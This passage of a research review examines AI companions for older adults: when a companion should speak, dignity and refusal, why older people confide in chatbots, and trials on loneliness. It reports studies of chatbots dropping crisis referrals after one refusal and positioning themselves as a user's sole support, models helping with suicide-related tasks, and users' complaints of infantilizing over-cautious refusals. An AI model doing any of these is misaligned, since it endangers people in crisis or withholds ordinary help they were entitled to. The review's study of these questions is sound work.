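A companion following the rule would mention the tablets to someone who was alone even if the moment was probably a bad one, but would start chatting only if a chat was at least twice as likely to be welcome as unwelcome. With friends in the room, it would need to be almost certain that small talk was welcome before starting any, which is roughly what the Swedish participants asked for.

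The rule also covers gentler approaches, such as ElliQ's light. Suppose a light inviting small talk has a benefit of only 0.6, because people often miss it, and a cost of 0.2, because it is easy to ignore. The companion should then switch on the light when p is above 0.25, and speak aloud instead only when p is above 0.82.

A companion can follow this rule and still become a nag. Just above the threshold for the medicine reminder, about five reminders in six come at a bad moment, but the rule favors speaking because the sixth is worth so much. The rule also treats each interruption as if it were the only one that day, so the companion will keep talking to someone who has had enough. If every bad moment added 1 to the cost of the next, the threshold for small talk would rise from 0.67 to 0.75 after one mistake and 0.80 after two.

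Estimating p is the hard part, and it is hardest with the people a proactive companion is meant to help. The software can learn from how a person responds when it speaks, but it gets no feedback when it stays silent. Suppose a grieving man ignores most of what a companion says in the first week. The estimate of p falls, the companion speaks less, and it soon has little chance of finding out that he would have liked a conversation in the third week. To avoid this, it would have to speak occasionally even when the rule calls for silence, which could itself be intrusive.

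### Experiments on interrupting

Studies of spoken interruption could help show when a companion should interrupt and how to do it politely, but their participants were not chosen for their age, and most were far younger than the people a companion is for. In *Eliciting Spoken Interruptions to Inform Proactive Speech Agent Design* (Edwards, Janssen and colleagues, 2021), 52 online workers with an average age of 29.4 had to interrupt someone playing the video game Tetris. They believed the player was live, but they were watching a recording. A message on the screen told them what to find out, such as the player's favourite ice cream flavour, and they chose when and how to ask.

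Many people waited until the game looked easier before interrupting the player. A few regularly gave a warning such as "excuse me", but most rarely did. People also spoke sooner when the screen marked the request as urgent. However, "urgent" here meant that the player would supposedly rate how disruptive the interruption was, and that this rating would count ten times as much towards a bonus as on other rounds. The question might still be about ice cream, so the result is a poor guide to how anyone would deliver a reminder about heart tablets.

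In the 2024 experiment, Edwards and colleagues gave some of these human habits to a synthetic voice. They showed 80 people, with an average age of 38.4, videos of the voice interrupting a Tetris player. One version of the voice adapted to the game. It spoke during easier moments, started sooner and talked faster when the round was urgent, said things like "hey" or "excuse me" when the game was easy, and rephrased its questions, so that "Do you have any cats or dogs?" became "Got any pets?" The other version read each question as written, about four seconds after its cue, and the researchers deliberately timed it to avoid the easier moments.

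The researchers expected viewers to prefer the voice that adapted. Instead, viewers rated it lower than the fixed voice for asking in an appropriate way (2.21 against 2.75 out of 5) and thought it less competent and dependable. The two scored about the same on timing (2.22 for the adaptive voice and 2.33 for the fixed one), and the small gap could be due to chance. The result on manner is less secure because the paper words that item in two conflicting ways, "appropriate" in one place and "disruptive" in another. But the lower score for competence and dependability, which came from a separate questionnaire, supports it.

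The researchers think the adaptive voice seemed inconsistent because viewers had no chance to learn why its behavior kept changing. Its casual phrasing may also have sounded rude. They changed everything at once, so they can't separate these explanations, and the viewers were only watching someone else's game. Still, the result doesn't fit the timing rule well, since a voice that chose good moments to speak scored no better on timing than one that avoided them. An older person may prefer a companion that always speaks after the morning news to one that speaks at well-chosen but unpredictable times, but these experiments couldn't test that.

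Edwards and colleagues also mention research on in-car alerts, in which an assertive voice was less pleasant than a milder one but more likely to get a response. The same trade-off applies to a companion's medicine reminders.

### Dignity and the right to refuse

A reminder can offend even when it comes at a good moment. *Could Robots Help Older People with Age-Related Nutritional Problems?*, a survey of potential users, found that older people were less likely than younger ones to accept a robot's reminders about meals and drinks, although the two groups did not differ significantly over diet advice or monitoring. The paper explains this with politeness theory, which holds that everyone tries to protect their public self-image, or "face". A reminder to drink water can feel like an order from someone who thinks you can't look after yourself.

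A developer could try to allow for this by raising C, the weight given to a bad moment. But that treats an insult as something a benefit can make up for, so a large enough benefit would outweigh any objection. If Brianne says she doesn't want reminders, the value of the tablets doesn't make it acceptable to remind her anyway. Coghlan and colleagues discuss this as paternalism, which means overriding people's choices for their own good. They also point out that help can strengthen a person's control over their life if they want it. A refusal therefore has to switch off the rule for that kind of message, whatever the values of p and B. People could agree in advance to exceptions, such as a smoke alarm.

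Somebody also has to decide the value of B. A daughter or an insurer may value an older woman's daily walk far more than the woman herself does. If they set the numbers, the threshold for speaking drops until almost any moment qualifies. Intuition Robotics partly addresses this with its robot ElliQ. According to Oitzman and Demaitre, relatives and clinicians can recommend goals, but ElliQ can't adopt one until the user agrees. This is a company description, not a tested result. A user who agreed in January to exercise more may also not welcome a suggestion to go for a walk on a wet afternoon in March.

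More specific controls would help. Coghlan and colleagues suggest that a robot remind people about medicine only when they have forgotten it, and offer them ways to remember for themselves next time. This would suit people like Jerry who are trying to keep their abilities. The idea is untested, and the robot would need a way to tell that the tablets were still in the box. Edwards and colleagues describe a negotiated interruption, in which the person can put off the message to a better time. In the research they cite, this helped people do better at the task they were already doing. A companion could ask "Is now a good time?" and accept a no, although anyone who hears that question 27 times a day will soon want to get rid of the companion.

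It should also be easy to pause a companion's unprompted talk without turning it off permanently. A withdrawn man who turns it off on a bad day may never turn it back on, leaving him with a device that speaks only when spoken to. A button that keeps the companion quiet until the next morning would give him a break for the day. He should still be able to stop unprompted talk for good, using a button that is easy to find.

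A companion that went quiet when visitors arrived would suit the Swedish card players, and it might spare Carmen the embarrassment of being found talking to it. Going quiet wouldn't help guests who object to the microphone unless the same setting turned that off too. The companion would then have no record of the evening unless its owner chose to tell it.

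## Why do some older people confide in AI rather than in someone they know?

When something is troubling them, some older people start a conversation with a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, even if they have children or friends they could tell. The most detailed evidence on why they do this comes from interviews with 18 people aged 50 to 77, reported in two papers. *When Humans Don't Feel Like an Option* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes when and why the participants turned to AI. *Designing with Tensions* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) covers what happened when the AI tried to send them to someone else. The papers have identical participant tables and share many quotations, so the second adds to the first but can't confirm it.

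Nine participants were men and nine were women. Six lived alone, and five were under 60. Thirteen used AI at least several times a week, mostly by typing to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Meta AI.

Participants had to be comfortable in English and to have already used a chatbot as a companion for expressing or thinking over their feelings. This excluded everyone who would never tell a chatbot their troubles, so the interviews can't show why some older people avoid doing so. The researchers found participants through Fei Yue Community Services, a Singapore charity, and people in touch with a charity are probably less isolated than the loneliest. The researchers also did not collect the chatbot conversations, so the interviews relied on participants' memories of them.

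### Reasons for turning to AI

The simplest reason was that it was too late at night to contact friends. A 63-year-old woman who couldn't sleep didn't want to disturb her friends close to midnight, so she talked to AI. A 59-year-old woman said of her friends, "they're asleep, so you switch to AI." Some also lacked company in the daytime. A 77-year-old woman laughed at something on television and had nobody to share it with. Her son and daughter lived overseas, and she didn't feel she could ring them at random.

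Even when someone was free to talk, participants often didn't want to burden them. The same 77-year-old thought that if she complained to her son, "he will probably think I'm so nagging". A 76-year-old woman worried about taking the same problem to her friends again and again. Several participants told other people about light or settled matters and kept back the heavy ones, so their friends may have thought these participants were doing better than they were.

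Fear of judgement also put people off confiding in someone they knew. A 75-year-old man liked AI because "it doesn't tell you you're a lousy person" and always showed him positive things. The 63-year-old thought that her friends could be biased and that AI would give fairer advice because it had no prior knowledge of her or them. Both were probably too generous to AI, since a chatbot that is always positive won't tell him when he is in the wrong, and one that has only her account of her friends will tend to take her side in a quarrel.

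The 75-year-old linked his reluctance to age, saying that as you get older, "you want to save face" and not embarrass yourself by telling a neighbour about personal problems. The 63-year-old had a friend who was too ashamed of a problem in her marriage to tell anyone. For people like these, even a kind friend who is available may be the wrong person to tell, because they will see that friend again.

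### The choice at a particular moment

Most participants were comparing AI with the contact they could get at that hour and on that subject, not with friendship in general. At midnight, the 63-year-old could either wake a friend or lie awake thinking. Shi and colleagues stress that people made this choice afresh each time rather than having a settled preference for machines. A woman might tell a friend about her holiday over lunch and tell ChatGPT about her marriage that night. The Oregon survey respondents who wrote that they would rather have a human or a pet could have meant it and still confided in AI at times.

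Some participants had no one they felt able to talk to for much of the day. A 76-year-old who lived alone worried that anyone she rang might be busy, but AI was "always available". A 77-year-old said she had nobody to confide in. Shi and colleagues conclude that even older people who live with family can lack a confidant, but their interviews give little support for this. Their example is the 77-year-old, and their table lists her as living alone, which fits better with her having children overseas.

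The interview questions may also have shaped the answers. The interviewers asked particularly about times when talking to other people seemed impossible, unsuitable or a burden, and the reasons participants gave fall into those same categories. The study describes such moments well, but it can't show how common they are, or how often the same people confide in AI when a willing friend is available.

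These reasons are not specific to old age. Users of AI companions in *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) also valued not being judged and not burdening other people with their troubles. Shi and colleagues accept that people of all ages turn to AI in this way, but argue that older people more often have no alternative. They also draw on socioemotional selectivity theory, which holds that people who feel their time is limited care more about emotionally meaningful contact. On this view, a broken-off conversation should hurt an older person more. But the theory could equally predict that older people save their troubles for their closest friends, and the interviews can't test either idea because they included no younger group for comparison.

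### Two complaints about redirection

Chatbots sometimes respond to distress by suggesting a friend, a relative or a helpline, and some then stop engaging with the subject. Several participants disliked this redirection, for two different reasons.

One complaint was that AI took decisions away from the person. A 50-year-old man felt that AI had taken charge when it referred him to a friend: "you're controlling me. I don't want that." A 67-year-old woman said she felt "pushed away", and thought that only the person should decide whether to go further into an emotional matter or stop. A 71-year-old man objected in the same way to pushy advice from AI that tried to dominate his decisions.

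The other was about being cut off before they had finished. A 58-year-old woman said that when AI told her to turn to friends, it gave her "a feeling of rejection". A 68-year-old woman who used AI every day said its replies began with encouragement and comfort but ended with a reminder that it was only an AI, which left her feeling "totally being wiped off". The 50-year-old called such reminders a "reality check" that distracted him from what he was feeling.

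Not interrupting someone doesn't necessarily give them control over the conversation, or vice versa. Suppose a woman is telling a chatbot about her sister's death. If it lets her finish the story and then closes the conversation, it hasn't interrupted her, but she has had no say in when the conversation ended. If it asks halfway through whether she would like to continue, stop or ring someone, she has control, but the question has interrupted her story.

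The most alarming comment came from the 76-year-old, who said that if AI was her only option and told her it could no longer help, "I think I will be in a breakdown." She was predicting her reaction to something that had not happened, and she used AI only several times a month. Her comment is still a reason for caution because she lived alone and doubted that anyone else would be available. Some of the other complaints were also predictions of how a person would feel. Shi and colleagues link at least seven of the 18 to complaints about redirection but don't say how many had ever experienced it. Nobody can check what the chatbots wrote without the conversations, and a reply that suggested a friend and also offered to go on talking might have felt like a dismissal.

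The researchers did not measure outcomes, so it is unknown whether anyone became more distressed after a redirection, or rang a friend the next day. Several participants found ways round it. A 62-year-old man asked again in different words, and a 67-year-old man said he would "just ask another AI" until he got the answer he wanted. For people like them, redirection is less disastrous than the 76-year-old feared, but it also protects them less than its designers presumably hoped.

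Younger people have reacted in similar ways. For *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), Tang, Qian and colleagues surveyed 21 mental health professionals and 32 people in the United States who used LLMs for mental health support, then interviewed 16 of them. One user said a refusal felt like losing a friend. Another had mentioned that a single drink now tired him more than several did when he was young, and the AI told him it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He found this "infantilizing" because he already knew he could see a doctor. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who had used AI in a mental health crisis, one person became frustrated because the AI kept telling them to call a helpline, and went to sleep instead of calling. In all, 16% of respondents went to sleep after talking to the AI, which the researchers treat as a sign that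 the immediate danger had eased, though not as the best result.

### What participants wanted instead

Participants accepted that AI should have limits. Their requests were mostly about how it should apply them:

- The user should help decide whether to go on. The 77-year-old suggested that the AI offer a choice between sharing more and stopping.
- It should not end an emotional conversation automatically. The 63-year-old pointed out that some people have no friends to turn to.
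- Warnings should be quiet. Suggestions included a blinking sign and an indicator that changes gradually as the conversation becomes more sensitive.
- Limits should depend on the subject. The 67-year-old woman thought criminal matters might need firm ones. The 76-year-old would accept a refusal to give medical advice but not a refusal to give comfort.
- It should notice trouble earlier. A 70-year-old man wanted it to pick up signs such as repeated mentions of not sleeping.
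- Users should be able to delete what they have said and check that it has gone.

Shi and colleagues add that people could say at the start whether they only want to vent or want some perspective, and the chatbot would ask fewer questions of those who want to vent.

Not everyone would like the quiet warnings. One user Tang and colleagues interviewed preferred a blunt refusal because she could see that something she had written had set off a safety rule. A gentler refusal within an apparently normal reply left her unsure what was happening. She suggested a "listening mode", in which the AI would stop replying in its usual voice but let the person keep talking. Several people in the study wanted chatbots to explain their limits before a conversation became personal. A mental health professional compared this with telling new patients that she must act if they seem likely to kill themselves.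 Such an explanation might also suit the older participants, since a referral should feel less like rejection if they have been told to expect it.

### The case for redirection

One of the two main reasons companies point people elsewhere is that a user may come to depend on the chatbot. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI says such cases are hard to detect and measure, and it has added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. In one sample exchange, a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people. ChatGPT answers that it is there to add to the good things people give them, not to replace them, and asks what makes talking to it easier.

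That reply points towards other people and keeps the conversation going. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) set a similar requirement for its models, which "should never change or quit the conversation" when discussing mental health. The rules also forbid replies that only say the model is not a therapist and give a helpline number. OpenAI's written rules had therefore already prohibited the abrupt redirection that participants described. Participants may have been remembering earlier versions, other companies' chatbots, or replies that followed the rules and still hurt.

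The other reason is danger, because a person who confides only in AI may leave everyone else unaware of a crisis, and a chatbot can't visit. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who, before her death, told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but didn't tell her parents, her therapist or her best friend. She was much younger than the Singapore participants, but an older person who wants to spare others or save face could stay just as silent.

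The professionals in Tang and colleagues' study generally supported referrals because they thought an LLM's replies were too unpredictable for a crisis. One user was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later decided that it had been right. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre, and users without such access were more likely to find referrals useless. When survey participants rated examples of refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), the average was 3.49 for the short-term effect and 4.07 for the long-term one. This is weak evidence that the hurt fades, because participants were judging scenarios, most of which came from published complaints.

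A warm, uninterrupted conversation with a chatbot isn't necessarily safe for someone who is suicidal, psychotic or manic. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), the non-profit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and such users. Recent models were much less likely than older ones to encourage suicide, but most were too willing to help with tasks such as writing a farewell note when they should have recognised the user's distress. Some urged the user to get support but did the harmful task in the same reply.

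### When the user says no

The Singapore participants wanted to be able to decline a referral and go on talking. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when someone in danger does this. In September 2026 the researchers ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, each beginning with a simulated user disclosing suicidal thoughts. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, the user declined, up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history. One scripted refusal was "you're the only one I can actually talk to", which is close to what the 76-year-old feared might one day be true of her.

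Every chatbot recommended outside help at the start, nearly always in its first reply, but they varied widely in how long they continued after refusals. Gemini 3.7 Flash was still recommending help after an average of 9.94 refusals, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after the first. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after one refusal in at least half of their conversations. In all five cases where the researchers could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer one stopped sooner.

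The chatbots that gave up sooner on directing users to other help were also more likely to present themselves as the user's support (the correlation between persisting and doing this was −0.80). When one user declined help and said they would rather keep talking, Claude Opus 5 answered that it was there and wasn't going anywhere. It also asked whether the user was safe, but no longer mentioned anyone else who could help. An older person who had felt "pushed away" by an earlier chatbot would probably have liked this reply. The researchers find it worrying because suicide prevention training teaches people to connect someone in crisis with help and not to become their main support.

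Repeating the referral isn't enough either. Only 0.7% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's replies after the change of subject included a question about the user's safety. The Claude models' replies after a refusal nearly always included one but rarely recommended outside help.

The simulated user had no age or history and always refused in the same words. The researchers tested the models without the extra safeguards that companies may build into their apps. The test covered only suicidal thoughts, so it doesn't show how chatbots respond to ordinary sadness. Even so, it suggests that the problem in a crisis may now be that some chatbots redirect people too little after they refuse.

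### Would the participants' proposals be safe?

The proposals work best for ordinary unhappiness. If a woman is upset about a quarrel with her sister, letting her finish does little harm, and afterwards she may be more open to a suggestion to ring her sister. Shi and colleagues advise letting users decide when to stop only in cases like this. They accept that the system has to step in when there is a credible risk of harm, whether or not the user agrees.

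The chatbot then has to tell the two situations apart, often from hints. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports on tests by the company Mpathic, in which chatbots handled explicit suicide risk better than less obvious cases and missed important clues in conversations about eating disorders. The 70-year-old's wish for AI that notices repeated sleeplessness is sensible, but it depends on picking up subtle signs, which the chatbots did less well in these tests.

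The proposals would not reduce dependence and could increase it, since someone who relies too much on a chatbot will usually choose to continue. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that longer conversations could deepen reliance or delay professional help, but they did not measure either effect.

As a compromise, a chatbot can let someone keep talking after they decline outside help, then suggest it again later. That would address the complaint about being cut off and much of the complaint about control. Some people would still resent a second suggestion, and nobody knows how many suggestions are best.

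OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes another approach, an optional feature in which an adult names one person in advance, and that person has to accept. If ChatGPT's monitoring software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, and if they agree that the risk is serious, the contact receives a short message with no transcript. The user can remove the contact at any time.

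This gives users a say while they are calm, but they need someone to name, and the 77-year-old said she had no one. It may be hardest for people who confide in AI to save face, because by asking a son to be the contact they would let him know that there might be something to worry about. It also contradicts the 59-year-old's belief that "nobody has the chance to see what I'm typing".

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a draft of China's rules for human-like AI required elderly users to register a guardian or emergency contact. It also required a human to take over the conversation if a user clearly raised self-harm. One scholar objected that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user had thought private could make things worse. The 50-year-old, who felt controlled by a suggestion to talk to a friend, would probably have objected too. According to the World Internet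 Conference (2026), the final rules forbid such systems from inducing emotional dependence that could distort people's real relationships.

Laws also limit how far companies can meet participants' wishes. California requires companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. New York Senate Bill S3008C requires AI companions to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start (no more than once a day) and at least every three hours in a long conversation. The 68-year-old might not mind a notice at the start, before she had begun to confide, but one that interrupted her three hours later, while she was talking about her husband, would be the kind of reminder she disliked.

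None of these rules requires a chatbot to find out why someone won't talk to another person. In Nepal and colleagues' test, only 173 of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help (2%) asked what was stopping the person from seeking it. The older participants could easily have answered that it was midnight, that their son would think them a nag, or that they were ashamed. If the hour was the only obstacle, the chatbot could keep the person company and suggest ringing a friend after breakfast. If they were afraid of nagging, it could help them find a way to tell their son. Suicide prevention courses teach this approach, but nobody has tested whether it would lead an older chatbot user to talk to someone.

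## Does an AI companion relieve loneliness, and does it take the place of people?

An AI companion could make someone less lonely while also reducing their contact with people. For example, a woman who talks to a chatbot at midnight because her friends are asleep may feel less alone, but then stop ringing them in the daytime. Of the studies below, only one, a trial in and around Tokyo, counted people's contacts both before and after they had a companion.

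### A robot with people behind it

The Tokyo trial used BOCCO emo, a small talking robot made by Yukai Engineering. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* reports that the researchers recruited 73 people aged 65 or over who lived alone and scored as lonely on a short questionnaire. They randomly chose 36 to have the robot for four weeks and gave the other 37 nothing until the study was over. The analysis covers the 68 who finished, 34 in each group. Their average age was 82, and 64 were women.

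Participants told the robot about their day or their worries. The robot sent the recordings to trained operators, who worked in shifts day and night and wrote replies for it to read aloud. Greetings, quizzes and reminders ran automatically, and relatives could type messages on a phone for the robot to speak. Participants averaged 5.5 exchanges a day, with a range of one to 18.

The table gives the average changes over the four weeks. The last column includes a 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well.

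| Measure | With the robot | Without it | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (20 to 80) | −3.7 | −0.6 | −3.1 (−5.9 to −0.4) |
| Well-being (0 to 25) | +2.1 | +0.1 | +1.9 (0.1 to 3.7) |
| Depression (0 to 24) | −2.0 | −0.7 | −1.3 (−3.3 to 0.7) |
| Contacts with other people per month | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.1 (−7.6 to 7.8) |

Loneliness fell more with the robot, but the difference is modest. It is about 3 points, equivalent to each person moving three of the scale's 20 answers by one step, such as from "sometimes" to "rarely". The researchers had planned the trial around a difference of 7 points, which an earlier trial had found with a robot seal, and even the favourable end of their interval falls short of that. The robot group also started out 1.9 points lonelier than the other group, which may account for some of the fall, because people who score high once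 tend to score closer to the average the next time.

Contact with other people hardly changed in either group. Participants began with about 37 contacts a month, counting meetings and phone calls with friends, neighbours and relatives. But with so few participants, the data are about as consistent with a loss of seven contacts a month, nearly a fifth, as with a gain of seven. Four weeks is also a short time for social habits to change.

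A few participants said the robot had helped them socially. One 84-year-old introduced it to her friends, which gave them something new to talk about, and an 89-year-old enjoyed talking with her daughter and grandchildren through it. The questionnaire asked about meeting people and phoning them, so some of this contact may not have been counted.

The biggest difficulty is that people wrote the personal replies. A 90-year-old woman said that talking to BOCCO was similar to communication between people, and a recently widowed woman of 77 found the daily conversations encouraging, but both were talking partly with staff. The comparison group had no operators, quizzes, reminders or messages from relatives. The trial therefore shows that human attention delivered through a robot, along with some automatic features, helps lonely people more than nothing does. It doesn't show what a robot would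 do without the operators.

The researchers think their result probably extends to automatic robots, because participants described experiences like those in studies of such robots. But they also suggest that the human replies made the conversations feel less mechanical and may have helped to reduce loneliness. If so, an automatic robot should reduce loneliness less. A current LLM might write replies that are just as good, but people may value a reply partly because a person wrote it, and the trial can't separate that effect from the effect of the reply's quality.

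### Why the pooled trials settle nothing

Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults*, pooled randomised trials of automatic systems. Three of the trials measured loneliness, with 95 people in the groups that used a system and 95 in comparison groups. The BOCCO emo trial is not among them, and would probably have been ineligible because it used human operators.

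The pooled effect was −0.67 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.57 to 1.23. The effect is in standard deviations because the trials used different versions of the loneliness scale. On the full 20-item scale, a standard deviation is about 10 points, so the best estimate is a fall of nearly 7 points, but the interval runs from a fall of about 26 points to a rise of about 12. From a starting score of 41, the average in the Tokyo robot group, that would mean a final score between 15, which is below the lowest possible score, and 53, which counts as high loneliness.

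The interval is this wide mainly because there are only three trials and their results disagree so much. It is the estimate plus or minus a multiplier times the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the estimate. The multiplier is 1.96 when there are many trials, but the cautious method that Gou and colleagues used raises it to 4.30 for three. The reported interval implies a standard error of about 0.44, so it extends about 1.9 (4.30 × 0.44) on either side of −0.67. With a multiplier of 1.96, it would run from about −1.54 to 0.20, which is much narrower but still includes zero.

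The trials also tested very different devices. One gave 50 Americans a voice assistant for 12 weeks. Another held weekly half-hour group sessions with PARO, the robot seal, for 118 people in Taiwan with mild dementia. The third put the humanoid robot Pepper in British care homes for two weeks, with 33 people. Gou and colleagues estimate that 89% of the variation between the results reflects real differences rather than chance. An average across such different devices wouldn't be much help to someone deciding whether to buy one for a parent.

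The researchers correctly conclude that current evidence doesn't support a significant effect on loneliness, but that doesn't mean companions have no effect. The Tokyo difference is roughly 0.3 standard deviations, well inside the interval, so the two results don't conflict.

Other reviews are more encouraging because they include more kinds of study. Satake and colleagues found that loneliness fell by 0.35 standard deviations across ten before-and-after studies, but these had no control groups. *Wired for companionship* (Mehrabi and Ghezelbash, 2025) pooled 19 studies of social robots, including pet robots and voice assistants, and found a significant fall in loneliness. Studies with comparison groups showed larger reductions than those without, which suggests that people recovering on their own can't explain the whole fall. But the reductions were also larger in institutions than among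 people living at home, so an older person living at home would probably benefit less than the average.

Gou and colleagues found clearer evidence on depression, which improved by a small average of 0.25 standard deviations across seven trials. The improvement came mainly from systems that trained memory and thinking, where it was 0.40. For systems meant to provide company, it was 0.07, with an interval from an improvement of 0.47 to a worsening of 0.33.

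### An Echo, and calls to a niece

Valerie Jones at the University of Nebraska-Lincoln and her team have studied older people who live alone and use an Amazon Echo, the loudspeaker that runs Alexa. For *Reducing Loneliness and Improving Social Support among Older Adults* (2024), Jones, Yan and colleagues gave Echos to 34 people aged 50 to 98 in independent living facilities. For 12 weeks, participants were to spend at least half an hour a day on a set routine that included greeting Alexa, asking for jokes and riddles, listening to music, meditating and calling people they already knew.

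The average answer to the loneliness questions, each rated from 1 to 4, fell from 1.85 to 1.65. That equals 4 points on the 20-to-80 scale, about the same as the fall in the Tokyo robot group. Elsewhere the paper gives the average fall as 0.27, or 5.4 points. Everyone in the study had a device, so there was no comparison group to show how much loneliness would have changed without one. Participants' sense of support from family and friends rose slightly, from 5.44 to 5.65 out of 7.

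Sixteen people had an Echo Show, which has a screen, and 18 had an Echo Dot, which doesn't. The median fall in loneliness was 0.45 with the screen and 0.15 without. The researchers suggest that people take in more when they both see and hear something. Video calls seem a simpler explanation, since a screen lets people see their family when they call. The gap could also have nothing to do with screens, because the researchers gave everyone in a building the same device to keep the groups from mixing. Anything else that made people in one building less lonely during the study would look like an effect of the device.

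In *The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness* (Bennett, 2026), Jones described a participant, called Richard in the article, who lived alone and had mild cognitive impairment. He used his Echo to video-call his niece and reached her at work on her combine harvester. "His face lit up," Jones said, because he hadn't seen her for a long time. The study can't show how much of the fall in loneliness came from calls like this and how much from Alexa's jokes.

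*Reducing Loneliness Among Aging Adults* (Jones, Hanus and colleagues, 2021) found a similar fall in loneliness among 16 people aged 77 to 96, from 2.22 to 1.99 on a five-point scale after four weeks. Loneliness fell most among people who often greeted Alexa, with phrases such as "Good night" or "Alexa, I'm home". The researchers suggest that treating the device like a person may help. But people who were lonelier at the start also greeted it more, and their scores had more room to fall. The analysis did not adjust for this.

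### The Guangzhou survey

The 2026 Guangzhou survey by Chen and colleagues better reflects how people use AI when nobody has given them a device and a routine. Of the 427 respondents, all aged 60 or over, 168 had used a chatbot in the previous three months for company, to share their day, to express feelings or to seek reassurance. The other 259 either didn't use one or used it only for practical tasks such as finding information. Most of the 168 used Doubao, a Chinese chatbot.

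Users scored an average of 5.01 on the three-question loneliness scale, which runs from 3 to 9, and nonusers scored 5.87. Users were less lonely even though they had fewer people to turn to, averaging 14.4 out of 30 on the Lubben scale of human contact, against 16.6 for nonusers. After the researchers adjusted for human contact, age, health, income, bereavement and other circumstances, the gap in loneliness grew from 0.86 points to 1.175 at the average Lubben score of 15.7.

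The gap was smaller among people with more human contact. If S is a person's Lubben score, the fitted gap is

gap = −1.175 + 0.587 × (S − 15.7) / 5

The gap shrinks by 0.587 for every five extra points on the Lubben scale. The first three rows below are the researchers' own estimates, and the last is extrapolated from the same lines.

| Lubben score | Nonusers' loneliness | Users' loneliness | Gap |
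|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6.67 | 5.06 | −1.61 |
| 16 | 6.01 | 4.87 | −1.14 |
| 20 | 5.35 | 4.68 | −0.67 |
| 25.7 | 4.41 | 4.41 | 0 |

The gap closes at 25.7, about 10 points above the average, because 1.175 / 0.587 is almost exactly 2 and each step is five points. Probably only about one respondent in twenty scored that high, so 25.7 is not a reliable cutoff for when AI company stops helping. The analysis also fits straight lines, which have to cross somewhere unless they are parallel.

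Chen and colleagues interpret the pattern as compensation, meaning that a conversation with AI matters more to someone with few people to talk to. They also note that people with many friends tend to be less lonely already, so their scores have less room to differ.

The size of the gap between users and nonusers is a reason to doubt that AI caused all of it. It is larger than the 0.858-point gap between people bereaved in the past year and everyone else. If it were all an effect of AI, chatting to Doubao would affect loneliness more than a recent bereavement does, even though more than a third of users chatted less than once a week. Users who chatted more often were also no less lonely than other users. This fits the idea that users and nonusers already differed, but lonelier people may chat more, which would hide a benefit.

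### Why one survey can't show cause

A gap like this could arise even if AI had no effect on loneliness. Suppose that 100 older people score 7 for loneliness and another 100 score 4. The less lonely people are more outgoing and more willing to try new things, so 60 of them start chatting to AI, compared with 20 of the lonelier ones. Nobody's loneliness changes. The 80 users then average (60 × 4 + 20 × 7) / 80 = 4.75, and the 120 nonusers average (40 × 4 + 80 × 7) / 120 = 6. That is a gap of 1.25 points, slightly larger than the one in Guangzhou.

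Adjusting for age, income and human contact removes this kind of gap only if those factors account for whatever makes some people both less lonely and more eager to try AI. Temperament would be hard to adjust for that way, and the survey didn't measure how lonely people were before they started using AI. Conversely, if the loneliest people are the first to try AI, the survey understates any benefit.

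The same problem affects the survey's other main result, on dependence. Users rated four statements from 1 to 5, including that they felt unsettled when their usual AI was unavailable and that they found it hard to limit conversations. Each extra point in their average rating was associated with 0.752 more points of loneliness. Someone at the top of the dependence scale would score about 3 points lonelier than someone at the bottom, half the range of the loneliness scale.

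This is consistent with the finding that users were less lonely than nonusers, because the 168 users could be less lonely on average and still include some very dependent people who were lonelier than most nonusers. Depending on AI might make a person lonelier, loneliness might make a person dependent, or something else, such as a bad year, might cause both. The researchers wrote the four statements themselves and have not yet validated them as a scale.

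The survey also can't show whether AI had taken the place of people. Users had smaller social networks, but they may have turned to AI because they had few friends, or seen less of their friends because they had AI. The researchers asked about friends and relatives only once, so they couldn't tell which came first.

### A year with Character.AI

Researchers have to question the same people more than once to get a better idea of what comes first. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to fictional characters and other personas. About a year later, 439 of them answered again. The researchers did not set out to sample older people, so the results are at best weak evidence about that group.

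People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to do so a year later. At that later point, those who chatted more, used the chatbots for company or told them more about themselves spent less time with other people in person. People who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The researchers conclude that sustained use of AI companions predicts lower well-being, largely through less contact with people.

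The estimated loss of well-being through reduced in-person contact is very small. In the researchers' model, someone whose use was one standard deviation more intense had 0.17 standard deviations less in-person contact, and each standard deviation of contact went with about 0.14 standard deviations of well-being. Multiplying the two gives a loss of about 0.02 standard deviations, too little for a person to notice but perhaps enough to matter across millions of users.

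The researchers asked about time spent with other people only in the second survey, so they can't show that anyone's contact fell. Someone who had few friends throughout would look the same in the data as someone whose friends had drifted away. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants didn't answer the second survey, and they may have differed from those who did.

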